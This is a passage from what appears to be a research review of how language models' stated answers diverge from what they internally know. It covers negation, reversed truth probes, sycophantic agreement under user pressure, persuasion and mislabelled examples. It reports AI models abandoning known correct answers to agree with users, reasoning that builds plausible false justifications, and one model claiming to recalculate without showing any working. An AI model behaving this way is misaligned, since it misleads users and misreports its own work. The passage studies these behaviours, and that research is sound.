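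A probe that detects recall could miss a divergence when the question is about a famous person. If a model answers "Chicago" when asked for Obama's birthplace, its hidden states may resemble those produced when it correctly recalls a fact about him, whether or not it has also stored "Honolulu". A more direct test would be to rank the two cities against each other, as Gekhman and colleagues did with candidate answers, although Obama's association with Chicago could also raise that city's score. Another test, which requires no access to the model's internals, is to ask for his birthplace in several neutral wordings. If the model consistently answered "Honolulu", that would show it had the answer.

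## Negated questions and statements

Adding "not" to a question usually makes its familiar answer wrong, so associations that normally help a language model can mislead it. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found that some models completed "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". The models associated flying with birds, and "cannot" did not weaken that association enough to change the answer.

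A model can complete many prompts without negation by adding up word associations. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", "Colosseum" favours words related to Italy and "country" favours the names of countries, so together they make "Italy" the most likely answer. This doesn't work for negation, because "not" can go with any concept and favours no answer by itself. Its effect should depend on the word it negates. For example, "not an amphibian" should make "frog" a less likely answer and "not a mammal" should make it more likely, so "not" can't contribute the same amount in every prompt.

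### A shift in the right direction

Zhou and colleagues wrote 162 questions and put each into four templates to make 648 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair was positive ("An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a") and the other negated ("An animal that is not an amphibian is a"). Each pair had two candidate answers, here "frog" and "dog", and a model was right if it gave the correct one the higher logit. Six open base models with roughly 7 billion parameters each were right on 92 to 97 percent of the positive prompts but 45 to 58 percent of the negated ones, where guessing would give 50 percent.

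The models did react to the "not". Zhou and colleagues measured this with sensitivity, the share of pairs in which negation moves the comparison towards the answer it makes correct:

logit("dog") − logit("frog") after the negated prompt > logit("dog") − logit("frog") after the positive prompt

Suppose "frog" has a logit of 14 and "dog" 10 after the positive prompt, and 12 and 11 after the negated prompt. The logit of "dog" minus that of "frog" rises from −4 to −1, so the pair counts as sensitive, even though the model still answers "frog". Sensitivity was 95 to 98 percent in all six models.

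A shift in the right direction is weaker evidence than a known answer. Even a tiny shift counts, and a model that became less sure of everything after "not" would also pass the test, because the gap between "frog" and "dog" would shrink. Zhou and colleagues repeated the calculation 500 times with randomly chosen answer words and never got as large an average shift. This rules out chance but not a general loss of confidence, which would have no consistent effect on random pairs of words.

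The positive prompts are another test of latent knowledge. Mistral answered 96 percent of them correctly but only 45 percent of the negated ones, so it got the positive prompt right and the negated one wrong in at least 51 percent of pairs. For the other five models, this minimum was between 36 and 47 percent. By this test, the models' answers often diverged from what they knew. But the test is lenient, because a model can pass it just by associating "amphibian" with "frog."

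### Shortcuts in the later layers

Attention heads in the later layers cause part of the problem by promoting the word that goes with the negated concept, as if the "not" weren't there. Zhou and colleagues tested this by restricting all the heads from a chosen layer onwards. At the end of the prompt, these heads could attend only to the current token and the first token, which carries no content, so they could no longer bring in information from words in between, such as "amphibian".

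Accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64 and 69 percent, with Mistral improving most, from 45 to 66 percent. The best layer to start from was always in the second half of the network, where accuracy on positive prompts had almost reached its usual level. The researchers picked the best layer for each model using the same prompts, so the gains are probably a little too high. The models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, so the shortcut can't explain all of their errors.

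The shortcut seems to form early in training. Across OLMo 2 checkpoints, accuracy on negated prompts first fell steeply, then partly recovered and levelled off.

Zhou and colleagues also traced how the models process "not" when they get it right. In Llama-3.1-8B, early layers copy information about "not" to the position of the word it negates, where a simple classifier could detect it almost perfectly by layer 4. Heads around layer 14 then carry the result to the end of the prompt. The logit lens suggests that these heads do two things:

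- **Construction:** they promote words that fit the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not a gas" or "America" for "not in Asia".
- **Suppression:** they push down words for the negated concept itself, such as "Europeans" when the phrase excludes Europe.

Over 80 percent of prompts showed signs of construction and over 30 percent showed signs of suppression, as judged by another language model. A prompt counted if even one word among the top ten from any of nine layers matched, so the absolute figures are generous. The comparison between them is more reliable because the judge used much the same procedure for both.

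### Judging whether a negated statement is true

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compares six base models with their post-trained versions. It mainly studies whether models can tell who wrote a text, but it includes a test on 748 pairs of negated statements about cities, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" (true) and "The city of Bokaro is not in India" (false). The models answered "True" or "False", and Laubrock scored how strongly they favoured one word over the other.

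The measure, d-prime, comes from signal detection theory:

d′ = √2 × z(AUROC)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 therefore corresponds to guessing, and a negative d′ means the model tends to rank false statements above true ones. With 748 pairs, the highest possible value is 4.54. Because d′ depends only on the ranking, a general bias towards "False" doesn't lower it.

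| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Linear probes separated true from false statements perfectly in every base model. OLMo 2's answers tracked the truth only weakly, with a d′ equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.71, while Apertus tended to rank false statements above true ones, with an equivalent AUROC of about 0.27. Both models answered "False" almost every time. Moving the cut-off helped Villuri and colleagues' small model a great deal, but it couldn't fix Apertus's reversed ranking. The scores of the Gemma base models are less reliable because these models gave only a small share of their probability to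 "True" and "False" combined.

Laubrock concludes that the base models represented the truth of the statements but misread it. The perfect probe scores don't quite establish this. Every statement in the set contains "not", so a probe trained on them can succeed by detecting whether the city and the country belong together and reversing the result, even if the model never combined that fact with the "not". The probes do show that the models represented the geographical facts. The answers confirm this, since OLMo 2 and Apertus judged the same kind of statement without "not" almost perfectly, with a d′ of at least 4.38.

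Results from a second probe support the same conclusion. Laubrock trained it on simple statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" and then applied it to the negated ones. It tended to rank false negated statements as truer than true ones, with a d′ of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus, apparently because it was still responding to whether city and country match. After the first stage of post-training, in which the models learned from example answers, the same kind of probe tended to rank true negated statements above false ones, weakly in OLMo 2 (0.69) and strongly in Apertus (3.05).

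Laubrock copied hidden states from the trained models into the base models to find where this training had its effect. In OLMo 2, copying only the layer 12 states at the statement's tokens transferred 82 percent of the improvement. Training had changed how the model represented a negated statement, so the base model's problem wasn't only in turning that representation into an answer. In Apertus, the statement's tokens transferred at most 23 percent, and most of the improvement appeared at the positions after the statement, where the model prepares its answer.

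The training data may explain the repair. Laubrock found that OLMo 2's example conversations include 2,685 requests to judge a statement true or false, and estimated that Apertus's include about 2,300. But the Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models didn't need the repair, because they ranked all or nearly all pairs correctly before any post-training.

### Why truth probes can come out reversed

Researchers have argued about backwards probes since 2023. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two methods of reading truth from hidden states, including Burns and colleagues' method, which needs no labels. They reported that the methods fail to generalise in very basic ways, and negated statements became the best-known example. They also argued that such methods would probably not work even if models had beliefs.

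In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation. Hidden states, they found, vary with truth along two directions. Let *t* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *n* be +1 for a statement without "not" and −1 for one with it. In simplified form, the part of the hidden state that depends on truth is

t × **g** + t × n × **p**

The general direction **g** tracks truth whether or not the statement contains "not", while the polarity direction **p** tracks truth with its sign reversed when "not" is present. For the city statements, the product of truth (t) and polarity (n) is +1 whenever the city is in the named country, so **p** tracks whether the city and country match, regardless of negation.

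A probe trained only on statements without "not" can't separate the two directions, and learns roughly **g** + **p**. On a true negated statement, the hidden state contains **g** − **p**. If the directions are at right angles, the probe's score is

(**g** + **p**) · (**g** − **p**) = |**g**|² − |**p**|²

The probe therefore classifies negated statements correctly where the general direction is stronger than the polarity direction, and labels true ones false and false ones true where it is weaker. A classifier that used both directions distinguished true simple statements from false ones with 94 percent accuracy, according to a summary of *Truth is Universal*.

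*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) showed that the balance between the general and polarity directions changes with depth in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38 percent of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10 percent. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on simple statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, which means it separated true from false almost perfectly but with the labels swapped. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each direction explained about 33 percent. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated and the probe worked on negated statements. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction account describes a transitional stage in the model's processing.

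In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the failures to the models used in earlier research. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the post-trained 70B model. However, success only required an AUROC above 0.5, which means better than chance. Bao and colleagues also used only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues later found the two directions about equally strong in the post-trained version. A deeper layer might have given a better result.

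Capability and depth both seem to matter, but neither guarantees that a probe will carry over to negated statements. A probe trained only on affirmative statements needs a separate test on negated ones before it is used on them. If it labels true negated statements false and false ones true, the model can appear to hold a false belief when only the probe is wrong.

### Negation in current models

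Newer models can handle "not" well when the prompt supplies the facts. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) gave models statements such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and asked whether a claim was true, false or impossible to determine. With one relevant statement and two irrelevant ones, Qwen3-8B was right 99 percent of the time and the smaller Phi-4 Mini 89 percent, but only three of the seven models tested passed all the tests. Models find negation even easier in translation. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) found that six open models kept negation almost perfectly when translating between languages. They also found that adding or subtracting a single vector inside a model usually inserted or removed the "not".

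Questions that require recall are harder, even for recent commercial assistants. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into ordinary questions, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Almost any city other than Madrid would be a correct answer. For the original questions each model had answered correctly, they counted how often it gave the same answer to the negated version.

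On average across the test sets, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer 52 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 40 percent. Six open models ranged from 37 to 71 percent. On the PopQA questions, the rates were 45 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 34 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. If the original question is the test of what a model knows, every repetition is a divergence, because a model that has just named Madrid as the capital has the information it needs to rule Madrid out.

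These rates probably exaggerate the practical problem. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, and an assistant might reasonably treat the "not" as a mistake and answer the more likely question. Yoon and colleagues checked that their questions were grammatical and clear, but deliberately didn't require them to sound natural. Luna and Sonnet also aren't their developers' most capable models. The results show that failures with negation aren't confined to small base models, but they don't measure how often the best assistants fail on questions people actually ask.

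The form of the negation also matters. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), a test of reasoning about what is likely or certain, found very different accuracy when the same negation was written as a prefix and with the word "not".

The more probable a model's original answer was, the more often the model repeated it when the question was negated. Models also had default replacements, such as "Paris" for a capital city, and did worse when the default was the answer they had to avoid. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 53 percent of the time when its original answer differed from the default, and 34 percent of the time when they were the same.

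When the models failed, negation still affected their internal processing, but too weakly to change the answer. One attention head in Gemma 3 12B normally gives about 37 percent of its attention to words like "Spain", from which it retrieves the answer. Negation cut this to 9 percent when the model succeeded, but only to 17 percent when it repeated the original answer. Yoon and colleagues describe models suppressing the original answer and promoting a favoured one from the same category, while Zhou and colleagues found that models mainly construct an opposite. The difference may come from the questions, since "not a gas" has natural opposites and "not the capital of Spain" has none.

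Yoon and colleagues then trained Gemma 3 12B to make the same correction more strongly. They set the target for each negated question by extending the model's own shift:

target logits = original logits + β × (negated logits − original logits)

Setting β to 1 leaves the model's output unchanged. In the invented frog example, negation moves the difference between "dog" and "frog" from −4 to −1, a shift of 3. Setting β to 2 doubles the shift and brings the difference to +2, so the answer becomes "dog". The method raises β until another answer leads by a margin, which is larger when the model was originally more confident.

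After training on PopQA questions, the model changed its answer on 97 percent of new ones, up from 58 percent. On the other five test sets, the rate rose from 47 to 85 percent, and accuracy on the original questions stayed about the same. The training targets never named a correct alternative, so the model must already have been shifting in a useful direction on most of these questions, but not far enough.

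## A user's opinion and pushback

Sycophantic agreement means giving up a correct answer to agree with a user's wrong opinion. It allows an unusually clear test of whether a model's answers diverge from what it knows. Researchers ask a question by itself and keep it only if the model answers correctly. They then ask it again with a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)", where B is wrong. If the model now picks B, the reason can't be ignorance unless the first answer was a lucky guess.

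*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes the switch with two quantities:

gap = log-probability of the model's own answer − log-probability of the option the user names

push = gap without the opinion − gap with the opinion

Suppose a model gives "helium" a probability of 90 percent and "hydrogen" 5 percent, a gap of ln(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9. If a user suggests hydrogen, the model can switch to it only if the push is at least 2.9. A push of 2 would close most of the gap without changing the stated answer. If the gap were only 0.1, a switch would be weak evidence of divergence, because the model barely preferred the right answer before the suggestion.

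Research on the subject usually starts from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues published in 2023. They distinguished several kinds of sycophancy: giving biased feedback on a user's work, agreeing with an answer the user has stated, backing down from an answer when the user asks "Are you sure?", and repeating the user's mistakes. They also looked for a cause in post-training, which rewards the responses people prefer. According to Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, that work showed that people, and the models trained to predict their preferences, give higher ratings to responses that affirm the user.

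### How an opinion reaches the answer

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, traced a stated opinion through three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They started from 2,476 questions on science, medicine and engineering in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and wrote three versions of each:

- The plain prompt has only the question and its four options. In one example, the model correctly picks D, helium.
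- The opinion prompt adds that the user believes the answer is B, hydrogen, and the model picks B.
- The label-swapped prompt has no opinion but exchanges the letters of helium and hydrogen. The model picks B again, and this time B is correct.

Both altered prompts change the model's letter from D to B, but only one contains an opinion, so comparing them separates the effect of the opinion from the ordinary process of finding an answer. To exclude lucky guesses, Chen and colleagues included only questions on which the model chose the right answer after every swap of letters or texts. Llama-3.1-8B's answer flipped for at least one of the three possible wrong opinions on 32.8 percent of the questions it knew by this standard. A single wrong opinion chosen at random would flip fewer answers.

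They then used activation patching. At one layer at a time, they copied the hidden state at the last position of the plain prompt into a run with one of the other prompts, and measured how far this restored the original letter:

restored share = (D − B after copying, minus D − B before copying) / (D − B in the plain prompt, minus D − B before copying)

Here D − B is the logit of D minus the logit of B. If this difference is 3 in the plain prompt and −2 in the opinion prompt, and copying a state raises it from −2 to 0.5, the restored share is 2.5/5, or one half.

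With the label-swapped prompt, copying had almost no effect before layer 17 and a large effect from there on, so Llama retrieves its answer at about that layer. With the opinion prompt, copying began to have an effect around layer 12. Some information about the user's opinion had therefore reached the last position several layers before the model retrieved any answer.

A small group of attention heads, which Chen and colleagues call opinion heads, passes on the user's wrong answer. These heads sit in the earlier layers and affect the answer only when the prompt contains an opinion. Probes could detect the user's wrong answer in their output, but not the right one. The later heads that retrieve answers do the same job in both altered prompts and carry whichever option the model is about to give.

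Replacing the outputs of four opinion heads with those from the plain prompt cut sycophantic agreement in Llama from 100 percent of the selected questions to 13.5 percent. Disabling a head is cruder, since the head may have other functions, but disabling a single head raised accuracy on opinion prompts by up to 44 percentage points and never lowered accuracy on plain prompts by more than 6. The other two models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, spread the opinion over more heads, and replacing the outputs of ten still left agreement at 19 and 23 percent, respectively.

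The opinion heads probably carry a kind of pointer to the option the user prefers, which later layers have to look up in the prompt. They don't simply copy a letter, since eight of Llama's ten most important opinion heads were the same on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer. Eight also recurred when the user gave the opinion in a second turn, and when the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" without naming it. Transplanting an opinion head's output into an unrelated question promoted the first user's answer only about a fifth as much as transplanting a retrieval head's output did.

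Seven of the ten heads were also among the top ten in the base model. In the post-trained model, the ten strongest had more than twice the effect they had in the base model, while the retrieval heads had hardly changed. This fits the idea that post-training strengthens a tendency the model had already learned from ordinary text.

### "Are you sure?"

A user can also object without proposing an answer. When Chen and colleagues replaced the opinion with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", only four of Llama's ten most important heads stayed the same. Several of the new heads carried the model's original, correct answer in the second turn, and restoring their earlier output brought that answer back. These heads seem to suppress the original answer, which allows another to replace it.

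This kind of pushback flipped the answers to 38.6 percent of known questions in Llama, 10.7 percent in Mistral and 0.8 percent in Gemma. Gemma's low rate left only 12 usable examples, too few to trace the heads.

Larger assistants also respond to opinions and pushback in different ways. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models on 240 short moral dilemmas. They replayed each conversation with and without one line of pressure, and counted how much more often the model changed its verdict when the line was there. For four of the models, the increases in percentage points were:

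| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten of the models, the ranking by how easily an opinion moved them was almost unrelated to the ranking by how easily a dispute did (average rank correlation −0.01). The two rankings agreed more when the models had to answer yes or no instead of replying freely. But pressure also made "no" more common whatever the question, which may explain part of that agreement. The dilemmas have no agreed right answers, so these figures measure how readily a model gives way, not how often it abandons something it knows.

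### Overridden or never retrieved

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that when a user states an opinion, the model often doesn't retrieve the right answer at all. The opinion has already reached the last position when retrieval starts, and the retrieval heads fetch the user's option instead. Changing a few heads is enough to restore the right answer, so the model still has the information it needs. But it doesn't seem to form the right answer at the last position and then override it.

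In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) found a similar mechanism for passages that argue for a wrong option. In Llama-3, most of the effect ran through one head in layer 17, which copies whichever option it attends to. Persuasive text redirected this head's attention, and when the persuasion worked, the head's output switched directly from the pattern for the right option to the pattern for the wrong one, with no gradual loss of confidence.

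Other researchers describe a late override. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B and saw the user's answer take over at about layer 19. But their curves show that the right answer never built up a strong lead when an opinion was present, which is at least as consistent with failed retrieval as with a late override. They could switch sycophantic agreement on and off by copying hidden states at layer 32, but that is the model's last layer, where the state already contains the answer.

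*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) makes the boldest claim, that pressure erases the right answer. The researchers gave three models medical exam questions followed by a wrong hint from a physician. They trained probes on hidden states from prompts without the hint to identify the right option. On questions where the hint changed Gemma-2-9B's answer, the probes' accuracy dropped after a late layer from above 90 percent to about 5 percent, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

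A score that far below chance means that the probes were picking out the hinted option. In the prompts without a hint, the right option on these questions was also the one the model was about to give, so a probe could have learned to detect the model's answer instead of the correct one. The layers where the takeover occurs also support this explanation. Joswin and colleagues place it at layer 17 in Llama and 28 in Gemma, exactly where Chen and colleagues found that those models begin to retrieve any answer. One of their examples also counts against erasure, because the model still used the relevant medical knowledge. Asked about a patient with untreated diabetes, it reasoned correctly that the urine would be low in bicarbonate, then chose the physician's option, in which bicarbonate is high.

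*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) concludes that models register the user's error. In twelve open models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, many of the attention heads that respond to false statements in isolation also respond to a user's false opinion. Disabling these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its sycophantic agreement from 28 to 81 percent, while its accuracy at judging separate statements stayed at about 70 percent. The heads evidently help the model resist wrong opinions. But Gemma-2-2B originally agreed with only 28 percent of those opinions, so an average over all of them may mostly reflect cases in which it resisted, and is weaker evidence about what happens when a model gives in.

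Pandey's account and Chen's may both be partly right, because recognising a wrong answer is a different task from producing the right one. A model could recognise that Sydney isn't the capital of Australia without having retrieved "Canberra". The experiments support the claim that models of this size have latent knowledge, in the sense that they can answer correctly once the user's opinion is removed or blocked. They don't show that the right answer is usually available at the last position when the model agrees with the user.

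### Agreement that develops during reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, so researchers can track how a user's opinion affects it sentence by sentence. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, tested four such models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on school science questions. A wrong suggestion by itself rarely misled them, so the questions came at the end of a five-turn conversation in which the user had described a personal stake or some uncertainty. Duszenko kept only questions that a model had answered correctly in more than half of ten neutral attempts, which is a fairly low bar for knowledge.

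To find the sentences that mattered, Duszenko cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model complete it 20 times from there:

importance of a sentence = accuracy when continuing from just before it − accuracy when continuing from just after it

A sentence is a sycophantic anchor if its importance is at least 0.5. If 16 of 20 completions are right without the sentence and 4 of 20 are right with it, its importance is 0.6. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 87 percent of the responses that ended in agreement contained a sycophantic anchor, compared with 13 percent of the correct responses. Most anchors came early, typically 5 to 15 percent of the way through the reasoning.

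One user, whose grandmother's village had been destroyed by a tsunami, suggested "tidal waves and sedimentation" as the events typical of plate boundaries. The model at first strongly favoured the right answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. When it mentioned the village in its fifth sentence, the log ratio of the right answer's probability to the user's fell from +5.4 to −2.4. This is a much clearer override than anything in the single-token experiments, because the model favoured the right answer before switching to the user's.

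Reasoning can therefore lead a model back to the right answer or away from it. About 41 percent of the anchors were plausible-sounding but false justifications, which could make the final answer more convincing to a user. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) likewise argues that reasoning reduces sycophancy but can mask it. All four of Duszenko's models were small, and large commercial models may behave differently.

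### Which properties of the pressure matter

Huang and Zhang wrote their opposing opinion at three levels of confidence, and its effect did not increase steadily with confidence. The model's own uncertainty mattered far more. A fairly confident opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on dilemmas where a model's answers had varied across 21 attempts than on those where all 21 had agreed. But Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 17.5 points more often under pressure even on dilemmas where it had given the same answer all 21 times.

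Studies conflict on how much claimed expertise sways a model. Wang and colleagues had users introduce themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts, and within any one model this changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4 percent. In Joswin and colleagues' medical questions, a wrong hint attributed to a physician reduced accuracy from roughly 60 percent to 15 percent in Llama, 29 percent in Qwen3-8B and 34 percent in Gemma. The same hint from a first-year student had almost no effect. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice of model can't fully explain the difference. The prompts also differed. Wang's users described themselves before the question, while Joswin's hints came after it and quoted someone else.

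Newer assistants do respond to how credible a source seems. Shapira and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna on exam questions that each model had answered correctly. The models adopted a wrong answer far more often when it came from an apparently reliable source than when it was only the user's belief. They also followed a source more often when the prompt described it as more accurate in the past.

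Wang and colleagues tested seven open models and found that "I believe" produced 13.6 percent more agreement on average than "they believe". Shapira and colleagues found that assistants also followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, though a claim from a credible third party had more influence than either.

Chen and colleagues' three models gave in more often when the user gave an opinion in a second turn, after the models had already answered, but this is only one round of pressure. *SPINE* (2026) is a benchmark for pressure that continues over many turns. *FIGS* (2026) reports on current assistants in conversations of several turns, where GPT-5.6 Sol broke a rule about resisting pressure in 178 of 390 cases and Grok 4.6 in 54. Gemini 3.8 Flash had 81 failures of the most severe kind, GPT-5.6 Sol had 50 and GPT-6 Astra had 12. These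 conversations differ in more than the number of objections, so the figures don't show the effect of each repeated objection.

Models can represent agreement with a user on facts quite differently from agreement on opinions. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained probes to detect one kind and tested them on the other. In Gemma-3-12B, a probe trained on factual cases had an AUROC of 0.91 on opinions, close to the 0.93 of a probe trained on opinions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.61 and 0.92. Models' behaviour can also differ between the two. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash were among the models most easily swayed on Huang and Zhang's dilemmas, but they barely changed their answers to arithmetic problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its arithmetic answers about 70 percentage points more often when given an opposing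 opinion. A test of moral or political agreement therefore doesn't show whether a model keeps to the facts it knows.

The size of these effects also depends on which questions researchers count. The models Wang and colleagues tested agreed with the user's wrong answer 63.7 percent of the time on average. That rate covers every question, including those the models couldn't answer correctly even when the prompt contained no opinion, so it mixes cases where the models diverged from what they knew with cases where they didn't know the answer.

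Post-training can greatly change the rate of sycophantic agreement. Pandey found that it fell from 39 percent in Llama-3.1-70B to 3.5 percent in Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same base model but newer post-training. The roles and incentives in a prompt also matter, independently of the user's beliefs.

### When giving in is reasonable

A user sometimes knows better than the model, so a model shouldn't ignore every correction. The experiments make agreement look worse than it is, because they usually give the user a wrong opinion on purpose and give the model no way to detect this.

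Bayes' rule shows how much a user's opinion should count. The model in the earlier example gives helium 90 percent and hydrogen 5 percent, which is odds of 18 to 1. If users are right 60 percent of the time on such questions, and their errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, a user is 0.6/(0.4/3), or 4.5, times as likely to suggest hydrogen when it is the answer as when helium is. That suggestion should lower the odds for helium to 4 to 1, so the model should keep its answer. If the suggestion comes from an expert who is right 95 percent of the time, the factor is 57 and the model should switch. On the log scale, where the gap between the two answers is 2.9, the ordinary user's opinion justifies a push of ln 4.5, or 1.5, and the expert's justifies ln 57, or 4.0. A model agrees too much if the opinion pushes it further than that.

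*BASIL* (2025) applies this kind of standard to language models. Social pressure made the models' estimates worse when they were already revising them too much. If they were revising too little, the pressure usually moved their estimates closer to the right ones, though only by accident. Outside artificial examples, nobody can say exactly how reliable an ordinary user is, so we don't know how far a user's opinion should move a model's estimate.

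Shapira and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing sources. They argue that factual sycophancy is mostly ordinary updating that gives the user's word too much weight, and that seeking approval explains little of it. When a user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually followed the source. Whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer also made little difference. That result doesn't rule out that the behaviour began as a way to win approval, because a model that learned to agree from people's ratings could keep agreeing even when the user won't see its answer.

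In two open models, researchers also set to zero 1,000 of the billions of weights, choosing ones that supported sycophantic agreement. The models then agreed with users less, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources. The same trade-off appears between assistants, so a low rate of agreement can reflect stubbornness as well as good judgement. In a test where half of the suggestions were right, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78 percent of the time. When the suggestion came from a credible source, Opus adopted it only 27 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet.

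Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose calling a response sycophantic only if the user gave a cue, the model moved towards it, and the move made the response less well grounded, for instance by dropping a needed correction. Changing an answer because of new evidence does not meet the third condition. A user who says only "I believe the answer is (B)" gives no new evidence except the belief itself.

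When the right answer is known, researchers can also check whether a model gives up correct or wrong answers. Huang and Zhang tested this with problems that required tracking two counters through many rounds of arithmetic. When given an opposing opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than correct ones. Under most kinds of pressure, it wrote out the calculation again in 70 to 91 percent of its replies, up from 15 percent, and the large majority of those replies ended with the right answer. For this model, much of the apparent sycophancy in a simple count of changed answers was self-correction.

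Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, gave up correct answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones. In one case, it had worked correctly through 54 rounds. After the user disagreed, it said it was recalculating, but it showed no working and gave a new, incorrect value.

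## Wording, roles, incentives and conversation history

A prompt that contains no one's opinion can still change a model's answer by wording the question differently, including wrongly answered examples, giving the model a character to play, or giving it a reason to say something false. Sometimes only the stated answer changes, and a probe on the hidden states still identifies the right one. Sometimes the probe's reading changes too, which makes it harder to tell what the model still knows.

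### Paraphrase and layout

Rewording had no overall effect on accuracy in Calderon and colleagues' tests, yet some answers in the study of first tokens depended on the layout of the prompt. The two results are compatible. Suppose rewording turns a share *a* of all answers from right to wrong and a share *b* from wrong to right:

change in accuracy = b − a

share of questions affected = a + b

If the shares a and b are both 5 percent, accuracy stays the same even though rewording affects one question in ten. Comparing average accuracy measures only b − a, but divergence depends on a + b, because the model gets every affected question right in one of the two wordings.

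Some answers would change even without rewording, because a model that samples its answers can contradict itself when asked the same question twice. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a test of honesty under pressure, guards against this by asking each neutral question three times. For yes-or-no matters it adds two related questions, and it credits a model with a belief only if all its answers agree. Larger models passed this check more often. Their answers may therefore depend less on wording, but the check doesn't isolate the effect of paraphrase, because the related questions ask about different details.

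A layout can also make a model lean towards one answer whatever the question. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, corrected for this in two-way tasks by counting the right label as chosen if its probability was above its own median across the dataset. If two layouts still give different results after such a correction, the difference is more likely to involve particular questions. A request for brevity could also matter if it cuts short the model's thinking as well as its answer, because thinking recovers many stored facts.

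### False examples in the prompt

Halawi and colleagues studied what happens inside a model when the prompt contains wrongly labelled examples. The models classified short texts, for instance by sentiment or topic. In the misleading prompts, the researchers swapped the labels consistently, for example by labelling every positive text "negative". They tested 11 models, all now old and with at most 20 billion parameters, on 14 datasets.

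With 40 examples in the prompt, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower when the labels were swapped than when they were correct. The model was partly following the swapped pattern, since on tasks with more than two labels it picked the label that fitted that pattern about twice as often as with no examples.

The logit lens showed where the wrong answers came from. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and with false examples. The two then parted at a particular depth, between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J for all but two datasets. With false examples, accuracy fell from there on. The researchers then switched off parts of the later layers (accuracy in percent):

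| Parts switched off | GPT-J, false examples | GPT-J, correct examples | GPT2-XL, false examples | GPT-NeoX, false examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 65.5 | 42.0 | 45.2 |
| All late layers | 47.7 | 64.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 |
| Late attention heads only | 47.6 | 64.5 | 46.1 | 44.4 |
| Other late networks only | 38.0 | 65.8 | 42.9 | 44.8 |

In GPT-J, nearly all the damage from false examples came from late attention heads, some of which attend to the earlier examples and copy their labels. Disabling five of these copying heads, about 1 percent of all heads, narrowed the performance gap between prompts with false examples and prompts with correct ones by 39 percent on average.

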